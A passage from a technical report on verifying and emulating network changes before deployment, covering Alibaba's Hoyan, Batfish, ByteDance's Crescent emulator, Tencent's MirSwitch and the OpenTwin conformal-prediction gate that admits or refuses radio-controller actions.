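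Yuan and colleagues credit Hoyan with preventing on the order of ten incidents a year and helping to cut misconfiguration's share of network incidents from 56% to 5%, though that share would also fall if other kinds of incident became more common. Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that the rate of incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in Hoyan's second year, but they had no comparison network without Hoyan.

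### Replacing part of the model with real router software

Few operators could maintain a model as Alibaba does. For *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 network engineers. Two thirds had heard of network verification but only 30% had tried to use it, and the most common obstacle was that the tools didn't support the features in their networks. The researchers, most of them at Google, had the same problem. Batfish failed to parse any of the 1,500 configurations they gave it from their own live network.

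One proposal replaces the first half of the calculation, which computes the forwarding tables. Real router software runs in containers, reads the configurations and exchanges routes until the tables settle. Batfish then uses those tables to analyze sets of packets as before. This approach is called model-free verification, although the second half still relies on a model of how routers forward packets.

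Their prototype exposed an error in Batfish's analysis of a line of three routers. On its own, Batfish reported that the middle router couldn't reach the first, but all three could reach one another when running Arista's real software. Batfish had ignored an interface's address because the line that set it came before the line that switched the interface to routing. A gate that relied on Batfish would have rejected a working configuration.

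The main drawback of emulation is the time and computing power it takes. Emulating 1,000 routers took a cluster of 17 machines. A 30-router copy of part of the live network, with millions of recorded routes from each outside neighbour, took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle. Later changes take only the settling time. When the outcome depends on timing, each run shows only one of the possible outcomes, and checking many combinations of link failures would take a separate run for each. Krentsel and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

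### Forward's claim of certainty

Forward Networks makes the strongest claims for this kind of calculation. Its product Forward Predict tests changes to routing, filters, firewalls and address translation, including changes that AI agents propose. The company's datasheet, *Forward Predict* (2026), contains the claim "Not an estimate. Not a guess." Help Net Security's *Forward launches Predict to test network changes before deployment* describes a model that "answers questions with mathematical certainty".

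In his interview with TechRadar, Handigol based the claim on header space analysis, together with Forward's full device coverage, fresh snapshots and hardware tests. Header space analysis deserves this confidence if the forwarding tables are correct, but a snapshot can't supply the tables of a network that doesn't exist yet. Erickson (2026), in *Today Your Network Can See Its Future*, explains that Predict models routing protocols such as BGP, including how they interact and settle. Birkner and colleagues found their bugs in this part of the calculation. Certainty is therefore easier to justify for a filter edit, which usually leaves the routes unchanged, than for a new BGP policy.

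Handigol also stresses that the result is deterministic, but a deterministic program can give the same wrong answer every time, as with the zone that Batfish reported as isolated. Forward's hardware tests should catch many such errors, but they can cover only the situations that someone thought to test.

The published evidence comes mainly from customers. An engineer at the trading company IG Group deliberately tried changes that would have cut off parts of its network, and Predict caught them. Kalra (2026), in *Forward Predict is now generally available*, quotes the same engineer saying that firewall changes now take about 95% less time. An operator deciding whether to let Predict approve an AI agent's changes would also need to know how often approved changes went wrong, but neither announcement gives that figure.

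### Load, delay and loss

A change can leave every destination reachable and still overload a link. Once Hoyan was catching most reachability errors, traffic load became one of the main causes of change-related incidents at Alibaba. *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Alibaba built in response, which can check whether any link would exceed 80% of its capacity during a change. Hoyan assigns measured flows to the predicted paths and adds up the load on each link. Like MirrorNet, it works with traffic totals instead of packets, so it can process billions of flows in minutes.

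Delay is harder to predict because it rises steeply as a link fills up. In the simplest queueing model, in which packets arrive at random and vary randomly in size, the average time a packet spends at a link is

T = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the time needed to transmit an average packet and ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity. On a link of 100 megabits per second with 1,000-byte packets, s is 0.08 milliseconds. If a controller raises the load from 70% to 90%, the average time rises from 0.27 to 0.8 milliseconds. If the traffic is really 5% higher than the twin's data shows, the load is 94.5% and the time is 1.45 milliseconds, or 82% more than predicted. At the original load, the same error in the data would have added only 13%.

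Real traffic comes in bursts, which this formula leaves out. A discrete-event packet simulator, such as the open-source ns-3, can reproduce them, but simulating every packet at every link takes a lot of computing. A full 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 million 1,000-byte packets a second. Assuming three events per packet and a simulator that processes a million events a second, one second of traffic on that link takes 37.5 seconds to simulate.

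Graph neural networks, which are learned models of connected items, predict performance without following packets. RouteNet, the best-known family of such models for this task, takes as input the topology, the paths and the traffic on each path. It represents every link and path by a list of numbers. It updates each path's numbers from the links it crosses, then each link's numbers from the paths that cross it. It repeats this several times because a path's delay depends on how busy its links are, while a link's load depends on how many packets the paths lost earlier. A final step turns each path's numbers into a predicted delay or loss. The computation grows with the number of links and paths instead of packets, so a prediction is much faster than a simulation.

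Auge and colleagues point out that a model that estimates delay needs another tool, such as Batfish, to work out the topology and forwarding first. If Batfish predicts the wrong path, the delay estimate will be wrong too. Developers also usually train these models on simulated traffic, so the models learn the simulator's simplifications.

A low average error is not enough for an admission gate, because the actions most worth refusing push a link close to capacity, where small errors in the traffic data have the largest effect on delay. An operator could use the learned model to discard clearly bad candidates and run the packet simulator only on candidates that bring a link close to capacity.

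## Running real device software in an emulated network

Because an emulated network runs the manufacturers' own software, it can show behaviour that a verifier's developers didn't know about.

Microsoft brought this technique to the scale of a cloud network. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes an emulator that runs device makers' software in containers and virtual machines, loads the live network's configurations into it and starts thousands of emulated devices in minutes. The emulator followed a two-year study of documented outages at all the major cloud providers. According to Microsoft, the study convinced its researchers that testing on an identical copy of the network could reveal most potential problems in advance.

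In Microsoft's main example, traffic between data centres in the same region crossed its wide-area network, and the company wanted to move it to new regional backbones without interrupting it. Engineers rehearsed the move in CrystalNet and found several obscure bugs in the tools and scripts that would carry it out. The real migration caused no incidents. The engineers also made no typing errors, which they put down to practice.

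One successful migration is weak evidence of how many outages an emulator prevents. The more useful finding is that the bugs were in the scripts, because a verifier checks configurations without running the program that installs them. Emulated routers accept the same logins and commands as real ones, so an unmodified script or AI controller can operate them.

### Building the copy

*Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how to build such a copy. It describes the emulator that engineers use to test changes at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. ByteDance's network has equipment from nearly all the major manufacturers.

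Each emulated device starts from an image, a file containing the manufacturer's operating system in a form that runs on an ordinary server. In 2024 most of ByteDance's suppliers offered only virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer. A couple also offered containers, which share the server's operating system and use fewer resources. Krentsel and colleagues reported that nearly all major router makers had containers by late 2025. The researchers ran 60 Arista containers, at 1 GB of memory each, on one machine with 128 GB. The largest image in ByteDance's list needs 16 GB, so the same machine would have memory for eight at most. Crescent therefore picks the smallest image that meets the device's needs. For example, one manufacturer has a small image with ten ports and a large one with 100. Crescent counts the ports the device needs before choosing between them.

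The live configuration usually won't work on the image without changes. Crescent renames the interfaces, because virtual devices may label them differently. It deletes the link encryption commands, because they can stop a routing protocol from starting on the emulated link. It also lowers the maximum packet size to one the server supports. These edits limit what the copy can test. For instance, it can't test a change to the encryption commands if Crescent has deleted them. Engineers also have to extend the software that makes these edits whenever a new kind of configuration appears.

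Generic router software needs much heavier editing. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) describes rebuilding five working company networks, designed for Cisco devices, with the open-source router FRR. It reports that manufacturers' commands and access lists have no one-to-one equivalents in FRR. Its developers verified that the translation preserved the topology, but it can't preserve Cisco-specific behaviour because the rebuilt networks don't run Cisco's code.

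A virtual cable then links devices on the same server, and a tunnel, which wraps each packet inside another, links devices on different servers. Linux takes longer to create each new tunnel as the number on a server grows, so Crescent places closely linked devices on the same server as far as memory allows. This cuts the network's startup time by a factor of up to 20 compared with random placement. Building a full copy still takes about an hour, so ByteDance keeps several copies running and attaches the devices under test to an idle one, which takes about two minutes.

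The copy also needs routes from outside networks, such as internet providers and public clouds. A simple way to supply them is with a small program that announces recorded routes to the emulated border routers. Crescent instead uses lightweight emulated routers that also receive announcements, so engineers can see what their own network would announce to its neighbours. This helps them catch a route leak, in which a network passes on routes it should have kept to itself and may attract traffic it can't handle.

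Traffic-engineering controllers can also connect to an emulated network, as they do in MirrorNet, the emulator that Miao and colleagues built at Tencent. Crescent gives controllers a separate virtual management network, so developers can test a controller without repackaging it.

### Running a change on the copy

ByteDance's engineers write each change as a procedure, which is a list of commands. Crescent applies one command, waits for the routes to settle and runs a set of checks before it continues. In tests that moved traffic off a device and back, the routes settled within ten seconds. The checks together take about a minute. Gao and colleagues measured them in trials with eight devices under test:

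| Check | What it looks for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration checker | Undefined names, departures from the standard template | 21 s |
| Route comparison | Routes that changed on any device since the last snapshot | 2 s |
| Ping test | Emulated servers that can't reach each other | 1 s |
| Verifier | Loops, and traffic that the network newly drops or delivers | 52–55 s |

The verifier takes its forwarding tables from the emulated devices, as in model-free verification.

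Checking after every command can reveal faults that exist only partway through a change. Suppose a procedure moves a site from an old link to a new one but shuts down the old link before the new one is up. The final network works, so comparing the configurations before and after the change would reveal no fault. But the check after the first command would show that the site had lost its connection.

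Some changes cause harm only when something else fails, so Crescent periodically imports the latest configurations and takes down important links and devices in the emulated copy. These trials exposed a border device without a setting it needed to prevent loops when certain links failed. They also exposed a wide-area network device without routes to some regions, which would have mattered only if another device had gone down.

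ByteDance updates the running copies once a day, so a trial may use configurations that are nearly a day old. A complete update takes three and a half minutes on average, so an admission gate could require one before each important test.

### Two failures at ByteDance

Vendor-specific behaviour played a part in two of ByteDance's past incidents. One involved BGP's loop detection. Every network that uses BGP with others has a number, and each route carries a list of the numbers of the networks it has passed through. Routers tend to prefer routes with shorter lists, so operators sometimes add extra numbers to make a route less attractive. A router that finds its own network's number in the list normally discards the route, because the route seems to have looped back.

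An engineer working on a device in ByteDance's global wide-area network added the network's own number to the route for one data centre. The device sent the route to a route reflector, which redistributes routes to other routers in the same network. The reflector checks for repeated numbers only on routes that arrive from other networks, so it passed the route on. The other devices, made by a different manufacturer, also check routes from inside the network. They treated the repeated number as a sign of a loop and dropped the route to the data centre.

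Gao and colleagues don't name the manufacturers, but network engineers had discussed the same difference between Cisco and Juniper routers years earlier. In Marques (2003), *iBGP routes and prepends*, a Juniper engineer quotes the draft BGP standard and says he understands the check to apply inside a network as well. The loop rule in the final standard, Rekhter, Li and Hares (2006), *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, is reproduced in the mailing-list thread *look for BGP routes containing local AS#* and doesn't distinguish between internal and external routes. But in *Junos L3VPN & AS-PATH LOOP* (2020), the network engineer Saku Ytti holds that the standard leaves the matter open and that neither manufacturer is wrong.

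A calculation that applies one rule to every router can't reproduce a network whose routers follow two different rules. If it checks only routes from other networks, it predicts that the route will reach every device, and the gate approves the change. If it checks all routes, the gate would block this change, but it would also block harmless ones in a network whose routers all use the looser check. A verifier that models each manufacturer separately could get both cases right, provided its developers know about the difference. Because the discussion had been public since 2003, this incident is a weaker argument against verifiers such as Hoyan than against calculating from the standard alone.

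The other incident is harder to predict by calculation. An operator drained a switch (moved traffic off it) by disabling its BGP neighbours, which belonged to a peer group, a named set of neighbours that share settings. Afterwards the operator enabled them again. On this manufacturer's switches, disabling the group also deletes the configuration lines that attach the neighbours to it, and enabling the neighbours doesn't restore those lines.

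The group's settings had lengthened the list on the routes through each neighbour, so the routes looked equally long and other devices split traffic between them. One neighbour came back without the settings, which made its route look shorter. All the traffic then took that link and congested it. If two links had each been running at 60% of capacity, one of them would now have had to carry 120%.

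A verifier would normally compare the configuration before the change with the one the engineer intends. Here the two were identical, because the operator meant only to switch something off and on again. The fault arose when the device deleted lines from its own configuration, which a verifier could predict only if someone had modelled the side effects of that command. An emulated switch running the manufacturer's software would delete the same lines. The route comparison would then show that an upstream device had gone from two available links to one, although the emulated switch couldn't carry enough traffic to show the congestion.

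Failures can also come from the interaction between two manufacturers' software, even if each works well alone. Krentsel and colleagues report that at Google, one manufacturer's routers sent an unusual but valid BGP message that crashed another's routing software, and part of the network went down. An emulation can reproduce such a crash only if it includes both manufacturers' devices and something triggers the message.

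### How much of the network to copy

In both of ByteDance's incidents, the harm appeared on devices that the engineer hadn't touched, so emulating only the changed device would have missed it. Emulating every device takes a lot of computing power, so CrystalNet looks for a safe boundary around the smallest set of devices whose emulation gives the same results as emulating the whole network. It replaces the devices outside the boundary with recorded routing announcements.

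Recorded route announcements don't change in response to the emulated network. Suppose routers A, B and C are all connected to one another, and B and C both reach a database through A. To test a change to A, engineers emulate A and B and replay C's recorded announcements. The change accidentally removes A's route to the database. In the emulation, B switches to the recorded route through C, and the test passes. In the live network, C would lose its route too, because that route also goes through A, and B would have no way to reach the database. The emulation boundary would be safe only if it included C.

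Automatically finding a safe boundary requires assumptions about how routes spread. CrystalNet's method assumes that routers rarely remove or rewrite a route's list of network numbers, which normally stops the route from returning to a network it has already crossed. It also expands the emulated area mainly upwards, from a data centre's switches towards the devices that connect data centres.

Gao and colleagues checked these assumptions against ByteDance's incidents. The company had on the order of 100 network incidents in three years, and changes caused about a third of them. Of those change-related incidents, 30% involved vendor-specific behaviour and over 90% happened on core devices, meaning the wide-area network and the top layer of switches in each data centre. Rewritten lists played a part in 15%. Another 55% were incidents between data centres, where the emulation would also have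 had to extend downwards. About 10% had both problems, so CrystalNet's method could have missed

15% + 55% − 10% = 60%.

If exactly 33 of 100 incidents came from changes, that would be about 20 incidents. Gao and colleagues reached the figure by analysing the method rather than running CrystalNet on each case. The figure applies to ByteDance's routing policies, so it doesn't show that the boundary was unsafe at Microsoft. It does show that operators should check a boundary method against their own past incidents before relying on it.

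Crescent always emulates all the core devices and a sample of the rest, instead of searching for a boundary. Each data centre has several parallel groups of switches, called planes, and Crescent samples one plane, with one device from each manufacturer at each level. The emulation includes thousands of devices, less than 2% of ByteDance's total, and runs on four large servers. At that density, a copy of the entire network would need more than 200 servers.

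If a change concerns a device outside the sample, Crescent adds that device and enough others to connect it to the core. In one example, a change affects eight similar switches from two manufacturers. Crescent emulates one switch from each manufacturer and seven of the 24 surrounding devices.

Emulating only a sample of devices works only if the devices left out behave like the ones included. ByteDance generates the configurations of its non-core devices from templates and regularly checks for deviations from them. Its engineers used the sampling method in hundreds of maintenance requests without causing a problem on the live network. Pepelnjak warns that an operator can't safely sample switches that have accumulated years of manual edits.

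Emulation that needs less hardware may eventually make the choice unnecessary. *REAL* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs unmodified router containers but replaces the packet-forwarding part with a light simulation. It also lets routes settle in one part of the network at a time, so less of the network has to be in memory at once. It emulated 1,000 devices four times faster than a leading simulator and fitted 4,500 on four ordinary servers. If the number of servers grows in proportion to the number of devices, 50,000 devices would need about 45 servers. The method depends on containers, so it doesn't help with equipment whose maker offers only a virtual machine.

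### Switches assembled from several makers' parts

Using a manufacturer's image assumes that one manufacturer supplied the whole device. No manufacturer's image matches the whitebox switches that large cloud companies increasingly use. These switches combine a forwarding chip from one company with optical parts and sensors from others, and many run a customised version of SONiC, an open-source operating system that Microsoft developed.

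*A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent also assembles emulated switches from parts. Tencent's emulator, MirSwitch, uses the same version of SONiC as the live switch and replaces the chip with a fast packet-forwarding program. A fake hardware-identity file makes SONiC load the real drivers for the other parts.

When Tencent replayed an hour of live traffic, all of it took the same paths in MirSwitch as in the live network. With ordinary software versions of SONiC, less than 65% did. A switch chooses among equally good links by applying a formula to each packet's header, and the paths differed because the ordinary software uses a different formula from the chip. A test of a failed link in that software would therefore show the wrong connections losing traffic.

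Tencent first tried to reproduce the chips more exactly with their manufacturers' simulators, but these were so slow that they made the emulated network less realistic. The two simulators could forward only 320 and 480 packets a second for the whole switch. A common protocol for detecting dead links sends a packet every tenth of a second, so a switch with 128 ports would need to handle 1,280 packets a second for that protocol alone.

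Engineers could use MirSwitch to troubleshoot 198 of 203 problems in Tencent's network over one year, compared with 108 for the manufacturers' software switches. Bugs in SONiC accounted for 57 of the 203, and sealed images can't help with those. These problems had already occurred in the live network, so the figures measure how much MirSwitch can reproduce once engineers know there is a fault, which is easier than detecting an unknown one before a change goes ahead.

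### Whether Crescent reduced incidents

ByteDance introduced Crescent in the second half of 2020 and made it mandatory for critical changes around the middle of 2022. Network incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after the introduction and fell further after the requirement. These two successive drops are better evidence that Crescent reduced incidents than a single downward trend would be.

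There was no comparison group, however. Meanwhile, the number of switches grew 7.5 times in three and a half years, and the number of changes grew even faster. If many of the additional changes were small and routine, the rate would have fallen even without an emulator. Engineers may also have written more careful procedures because they knew Crescent would test them.

Even if Crescent caused the whole drop, running real device software may not account for all of it. Crescent also includes a configuration checker and a verifier, and 70% of the earlier change-related incidents did not involve vendor-specific behaviour. Simpler tools might have caught many of those. Separating the effects would require a record of which check stopped each bad change, which Gao and colleagues do not publish. They also do not count false refusals. They were still planning to measure how closely the emulated forwarding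 tables match the live ones, and they acknowledge that Crescent misses hardware faults and traffic-load problems.

The emulator became mandatory two years after it was introduced, which also suggests how much work it takes to require such testing. The main obstacles were limited computing capacity, missing software images from manufacturers, and an interface that engineers found hard to use.

### Keeping the copy away from the live network

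An emulator can disturb the network it is meant to protect. The emulator Crescent runs on servers in ByteDance's live network, and each emulated device has a management connection to its server. Docker, the software that runs the containers, automatically adds a default route to these connections that lets the device reach other addresses. In one case nobody had removed this route, so an emulated device following its copied configuration sent log messages to the live monitoring system.

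The monitoring system couldn't distinguish the emulated device from the real one. Messages from the emulated device reported many links as down, so operators received alarms about failures that had not happened, and finding the cause took a great deal of effort. Under the IETF's document on network maps, designers are supposed to prevent this confusion between simulated and real state. Crescent now removes the default route from every container and disables logging to the live system when it adapts a configuration.

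A copied configuration can cause worse problems than false alarms, because it can contain the addresses of live routers and the credentials for connecting to them. An emulated router that reached a live one could announce routes to it and redirect real traffic. An AI controller under test could also send commands to real devices if it had a path to them. A firewall around the emulation that blocks everything by default is safer than deleting the dangerous settings one by one, because engineers may miss some. The only exceptions should be the connections that collect data and let engineers log in.

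## Approving a radio controller's action in under a second

An engineer can wait for an emulated network to start up and its routes to settle, but an xApp in a radio network can wait a second at most. Zhang and colleagues built OpenTwin, a digital twin that checks xApp actions, around a simulator that takes about 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. According to their model of its running time, doubling the number of cells and the number of phones makes the simulator about 4.4 times slower.

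Since no single company is responsible for both the xApp and the base stations, the operator needs a check at the point where commands enter the network. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) describes one option, in which the fast controller only compares each action with stored limits. Actions outside the limits go to a slower controller for a full check, and another program looks for harmful patterns after actions have run. This design deliberately gives up some safety for speed. For example, a stored limit on how far an xApp may lower a cell's power does not reflect how busy the neighbouring cells are at that moment.

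OpenTwin runs its slow simulator in the background ahead of time and uses a short formula to predict the result of each proposed action. The whole check takes about 7.5 microseconds. Knowing how far to trust the prediction is harder than making it quickly.

### Building a twin from measurements

Base stations regularly send the controller measurements such as cell load, signal quality and the number of active phones. OpenTwin has to find simulator settings that would produce the same measurements. Its developers ran the simulator 300 times with known settings and trained a model to infer the settings from the measurements. They then gave the model the measurements from the network they wanted to copy.

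The model recovered some settings well, with an average error of 4.4% for packet size and 10.8% for bandwidth. For buffer size, which is how much unsent data a base station can hold, the error was 147%. The buffers in these tests never came close to full, so their size had no effect on any measurement. A rule for handing phones from one cell to another is just as hard to recover if it is never triggered.

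OpenTwin then tries variations on the estimated settings, simulates each one and keeps the one that best matches the network. This search usually stops improving after about twenty simulation runs. It reduced the mismatch in the measurements from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of the 11 numerical settings moved closer to their true values, and the rest moved further away. Many combinations of settings produce nearly the same measurements, so a good match does not show that the twin has the right settings.

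Measurements taken before an action may not reveal a wrong setting in the twin, because the action itself changes the conditions. Suppose a real base station can hold 100 waiting packets and its twin can hold 1,000. Both produce the same measurements as long as no more than 50 packets are waiting. If the controller then puts a neighbouring cell to sleep and that cell's traffic means 300 packets have to wait, the twin predicts only a delay, but the real base station drops some of the packets.

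#### Correcting the output

The simulator simplifies radio conditions, so its output is somewhat wrong even with good settings. OpenTwin corrects the output with two filters that continuously learn how simulated values relate to measured ones. If the simulator keeps giving a load of 40% when the measured load is 44%, the filters learn to multiply by 1.1. One filter follows gradual changes better, and the other adapts within a few readings after a sudden change. OpenTwin blends their results, giving more weight to whichever filter has recently been more accurate.

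Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on seven network sizes, from four cells with four phones to 16 cells with 16 phones. The median error was between 14.4% and 34.9% before correction and between 2.7% and 6.5% afterward. Two simulator runs with the same settings but different random numbers differ by about as much as the remaining error, so there was little left to correct.

In a harder test, the twin had to copy a network running OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G system that shared none of the twin's code. Only the network's radio channel was imitated in software. The two systems had only four measurements in common. Average errors on these were 0.2% to 4.9% while traffic was steady, but 10% to 20% in runs where it changed. The errors varied widely between those runs, partly because one run left a cell idle, and even a small error is a large percentage of a load near zero.

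These errors measure how well the twin matches the network's current state, not how well it predicts the result of an action. The gate therefore keeps a separate record of how far outcomes were from the twin's predictions.

### Noticing that the twin is out of date

The filters can correct for moderate changes, but the simulator needs new settings after a larger one, such as a change in the equipment or traffic pattern. To detect these larger changes, OpenTwin calculates a deviation score after every set of measurements. The score is a weighted average of the differences between the corrected output and the measurements, in percent.

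Rebuilding the twin whenever the score passes a fixed limit would cause many false alarms, because the score also varies by chance and the system checks it constantly. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 readings without drift and applied a standard statistical test to every reading. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate when used once, but it raised a false alarm in 51% of these runs.

OpenTwin's detector accumulates evidence instead. It keeps a number, E, that starts at 1, and each reading multiplies E by

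exp(δz − δ²/2)

where z is how many standard deviations the score is above its normal average, and δ is an assumed size for the drift. The real size isn't known in advance, so OpenTwin runs the calculation for several values of δ and averages the results.

In the tests, the score normally averaged 2.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. With δ = 1, a reading at the normal average multiplies E by 0.61, and a reading of 5.7%, two standard deviations higher, multiplies it by 4.5. One high reading followed by four normal ones leaves E below 1. Five high readings in a row take E past 1,000, the level at which OpenTwin raises an alarm, finds new settings and restarts the simulator.

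While the twin matches the network, E does not grow on average. If large upward jumps in the score are rare, the chance that E ever reaches 1,000 between restarts is therefore at most one in 1,000, however often the system checks. With the same 5% false alarm allowance as the standard test, this detector raised a false alarm in 2.3% of runs.

The detector takes 2.5 readings on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, but 69 readings for a shift of half a standard deviation. At one reading per second, a small shift could go undetected for more than a minute. In the OpenAirInterface tests, the detector flagged five of eight planned traffic changes one reading after they began, as well as an unplanned failure of a traffic source. Of the other three changes, one came while the twin was already restarting, and the filters absorbed two.

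### Turning past errors into an admission rule

The gate relies on conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard version. It takes predictions with known outcomes that were not used to train the model, and sorts them by the size of the error. With 39 predictions and a target of 90%, it picks the 36th smallest error, because (39 + 1) × 0.9 = 36. The next outcome then has at least a 90% chance of falling within that distance of its prediction. This holds even for a bad model, but the ranges will be too wide to be useful.

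The number of past cases limits how strict the target can be. OpenTwin had 39 past cases in its longer runs, so it could not start with an error budget below 1/40, or 2.5%. A target of 98%, which means a budget of 2%, would require the 40th smallest of 39 errors, which doesn't exist.

Standard conformal prediction also assumes that the past cases and the new one come from the same conditions, which is not true of a network whose traffic changes through the day. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the method after every outcome according to whether the last range was wide enough. OpenTwin's version adjusts the radius, which is the distance from the prediction to the edge of the range:

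q(t+1) = max(0, q(t) + γ(err(t) − α))

Here q(t) is the radius at decision step t, as a percentage of the predicted value. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside. The operator chooses α, the share of misses to allow. The step size γ sets how quickly the radius changes, and taking the maximum with 0 keeps it from going negative.

Suppose the only measurement is the load on a neighbouring cell, the operator's cap is 50%, and the radius is currently 10% of the predicted load. If an action's predicted load is 44%, the range is 39.6% to 48.4%, which is entirely below the cap, so the gate admits the action. If the predicted load is 46%, the range is 41.4% to 50.6%. The gate rejects this action because the range extends above the cap, even though the prediction is below it.

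The gate then learns from what happens. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the admitted action could affect the radius in these ways:

| Actual load | Inside the range? | Below the cap? | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | Yes | Yes | 9.95% |
| 49% | No, a miss | Yes | 10.45% |
| 52% | No, a miss | No, a false approval | 10.45% |

A miss raises the radius by 0.45 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.05, so one miss cancels out nine good predictions. The radius therefore stays level when one outcome in ten is a miss, the share the operator allowed.

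OpenTwin's real score averages the errors of several measurements, which makes the gate stricter. With two equally weighted measurements and a radius of 10%, the range includes outcomes in which one prediction is exactly right and the other is off by 20%. An action with a predicted load of 44% could then produce a load of 52.8%, so the gate would reject it. The gate could admit a predicted load of at most about 41.7%.

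If the gate rejects an action, the xApp can use another that passes. If none passes, the network stays as it is, and the gate compares the next measurements with what it predicted would happen without any action.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The gate approves an action only if every outcome in the range is safe. If an approved action has an unsafe outcome, that outcome must lie outside the range, which counts as a miss. Any limit on misses therefore also limits false approvals, even if the formula that predicts the load is inaccurate.

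The limit comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps, they raise the radius by at least γ × (number of misses − αT). But the radius can't keep rising. The gate counts any error above a chosen maximum, B, as equal to B, so no further misses can occur once the radius reaches B. Dividing by γT gives

miss rate ≤ α + (B + γ)/(γT)

The last term is the slack in the guarantee. With B = 50 and γ = 0.5, the slack is about 2.9 after 35 steps. The limit on the miss rate is then 3.0, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 1. The limit first drops below 1 after 113 steps, and the slack falls to 0.01 after 10,000.

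Zhang and colleagues seem to have used a smaller step size. In their runs of up to 35 steps, the radius could grow by at most 1.75 percentage points, which suggests a step size γ of about 0.05. With that step size, the slack would still be about 0.1 after 10,000 steps.

A larger step size makes the guarantee meaningful sooner but the radius less stable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that with a constant step size, the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating even when conditions never change. Shrinking the steps over time lets the radius settle, but the slack takes longer to disappear.

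The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular step. According to *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023), a method that makes no assumptions about the data could extend the guarantee to every step only by using infinitely wide ranges, and a gate with such ranges would refuse every action. With a finite radius, misses can cluster. If conditions suddenly changed while the radius was near zero, the gate in the example could miss 112 times in a row before the radius reached 50.

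#### Steps and approvals

The guarantee applies to the rate of false approvals per decision step, but an operator probably cares more about the share of approved actions that are unsafe. Suppose the gate approves an action on one step in ten and leaves the network alone on the other nine. Predicting the result of doing nothing is usually easier, so those nine steps might all be hits. Each hit would lower the radius by 0.05, and together they would cancel the increase from one miss. Every approved action could then be unsafe while the miss rate stayed at 10%.

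The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that prediction ranges with the right error rate overall can be wrong much more often among the cases selected for follow-up. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a forecasting test on electricity prices and corrected it by updating the threshold only on the selected cases. A gate built this way would update its radius only after approved actions. It would learn more slowly, because approving an action on one step in ten means a tenth as many updates.

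An average over all actions can also hide the risk of one kind of action. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, use the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe whenever it recommends surgery. Their method gives a separate guarantee for each action. For a radio controller, this could mean separate error rates for putting cells to sleep and for changing their power. Their theory covers a fixed list of separate actions, so it would need further work to handle a power level that can take any value.

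#### What counts as unsafe

If the cap is 50%, a load of 51% and a load of 100% each count as one violation. An operator who considers the 100% load much worse has to lower the cap or choose a smaller budget, and either change makes the gate refuse more safe actions.

The guarantee also covers only the measurements that define the safe region. In the simulated tests, the safe region required a load of at most 50% and a signal-to-noise ratio above −12 decibels. An action that cut off an emergency call but kept both measurements within their limits would count as safe.

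### How the gate performed

With conditions unchanged, the share of outcomes inside the gate's range was within four percentage points of the target. The share was 0.843 when traffic drifted and 0.852 when it came in bursts, against a target of 0.90. The radius would have had to grow by 3.5 to 9.6 percentage points to cover the new errors, and these runs, at 27 to 35 steps, were too short for that. The guarantee gives no useful bound for runs this short, so the shortfall doesn't contradict it. But a gate that restarts after every large change could spend much of its time in this early phase.

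There were still few false approvals. The gate had already refused the action in at least 69.6% of the steps with a miss. At a budget of 0.05, the worst drifting scenario had a false-approval rate of 0.0016 per step. Without a gate, the xApp left the safe region on 34.6% of steps in normal conditions and 11.1% under drift.

The trade-off is that the gate also refuses safe actions. Zhang and colleagues measured these false refusals in 210 runs under drift, where they could see the true outcome of every action, including the refused ones. At the loosest budget, 0.30, the gate admitted 47% of the safe actions and kept 40% of the energy saving that perfect foresight would have achieved. Of the actions it admitted, 92.3% were safe, so about one approval in 13 was false. That rate is much lower than the budget allowed, but it may still be too high for an operator whose actions affect thousands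 of phones.

In their power model, an idle large cell draws about 780 watts and a sleeping one about 450, so refusing to let a cell sleep for an hour wastes about a third of a kilowatt-hour. Wasting that energy does less harm than dropping calls, so a strict gate makes sense for this action. It would be harder to justify for an action that repairs a fault, because refusing the repair leaves users without service.

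The gate was also selective. At the same budget, it admitted 26.5% of the actions from a cautious cell-sleep policy and only 1.9% of those from a deliberately unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy inside the twin, and the gate admitted about a fifth of its proposals, compared with 0.3% for a policy that always put the busiest cell to sleep.

#### On radio hardware

The most realistic trial used POWDER, a wireless test facility at the University of Utah. A base station running OpenAirInterface on a programmable radio served a commercial 5G modem over a cable. A device on the cable could weaken the signal by a set amount, so the researchers knew exactly how good the connection was and could repeat each test.

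The operator's limit in this trial was a minimum download speed of 30 megabits per second, and the radius was 11%. The gate approved every reduction in signal strength up to 30 decibels and refused reductions of 35 and 40. The researchers made the two refused changes anyway. The speed fell below the minimum at 40 decibels, so that refusal was correct, but it stayed just above the minimum at 35, so that refusal was false.

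The trial shows that the gate can separate safe from unsafe changes on a real radio signal. But the radius was fixed during the session, so the trial did not test the update rule that the guarantee depends on. It also used just one modem, connected by cable, so it did not test the formula for moving phones from a sleeping cell to its neighbour.

#### When doing nothing is not an option

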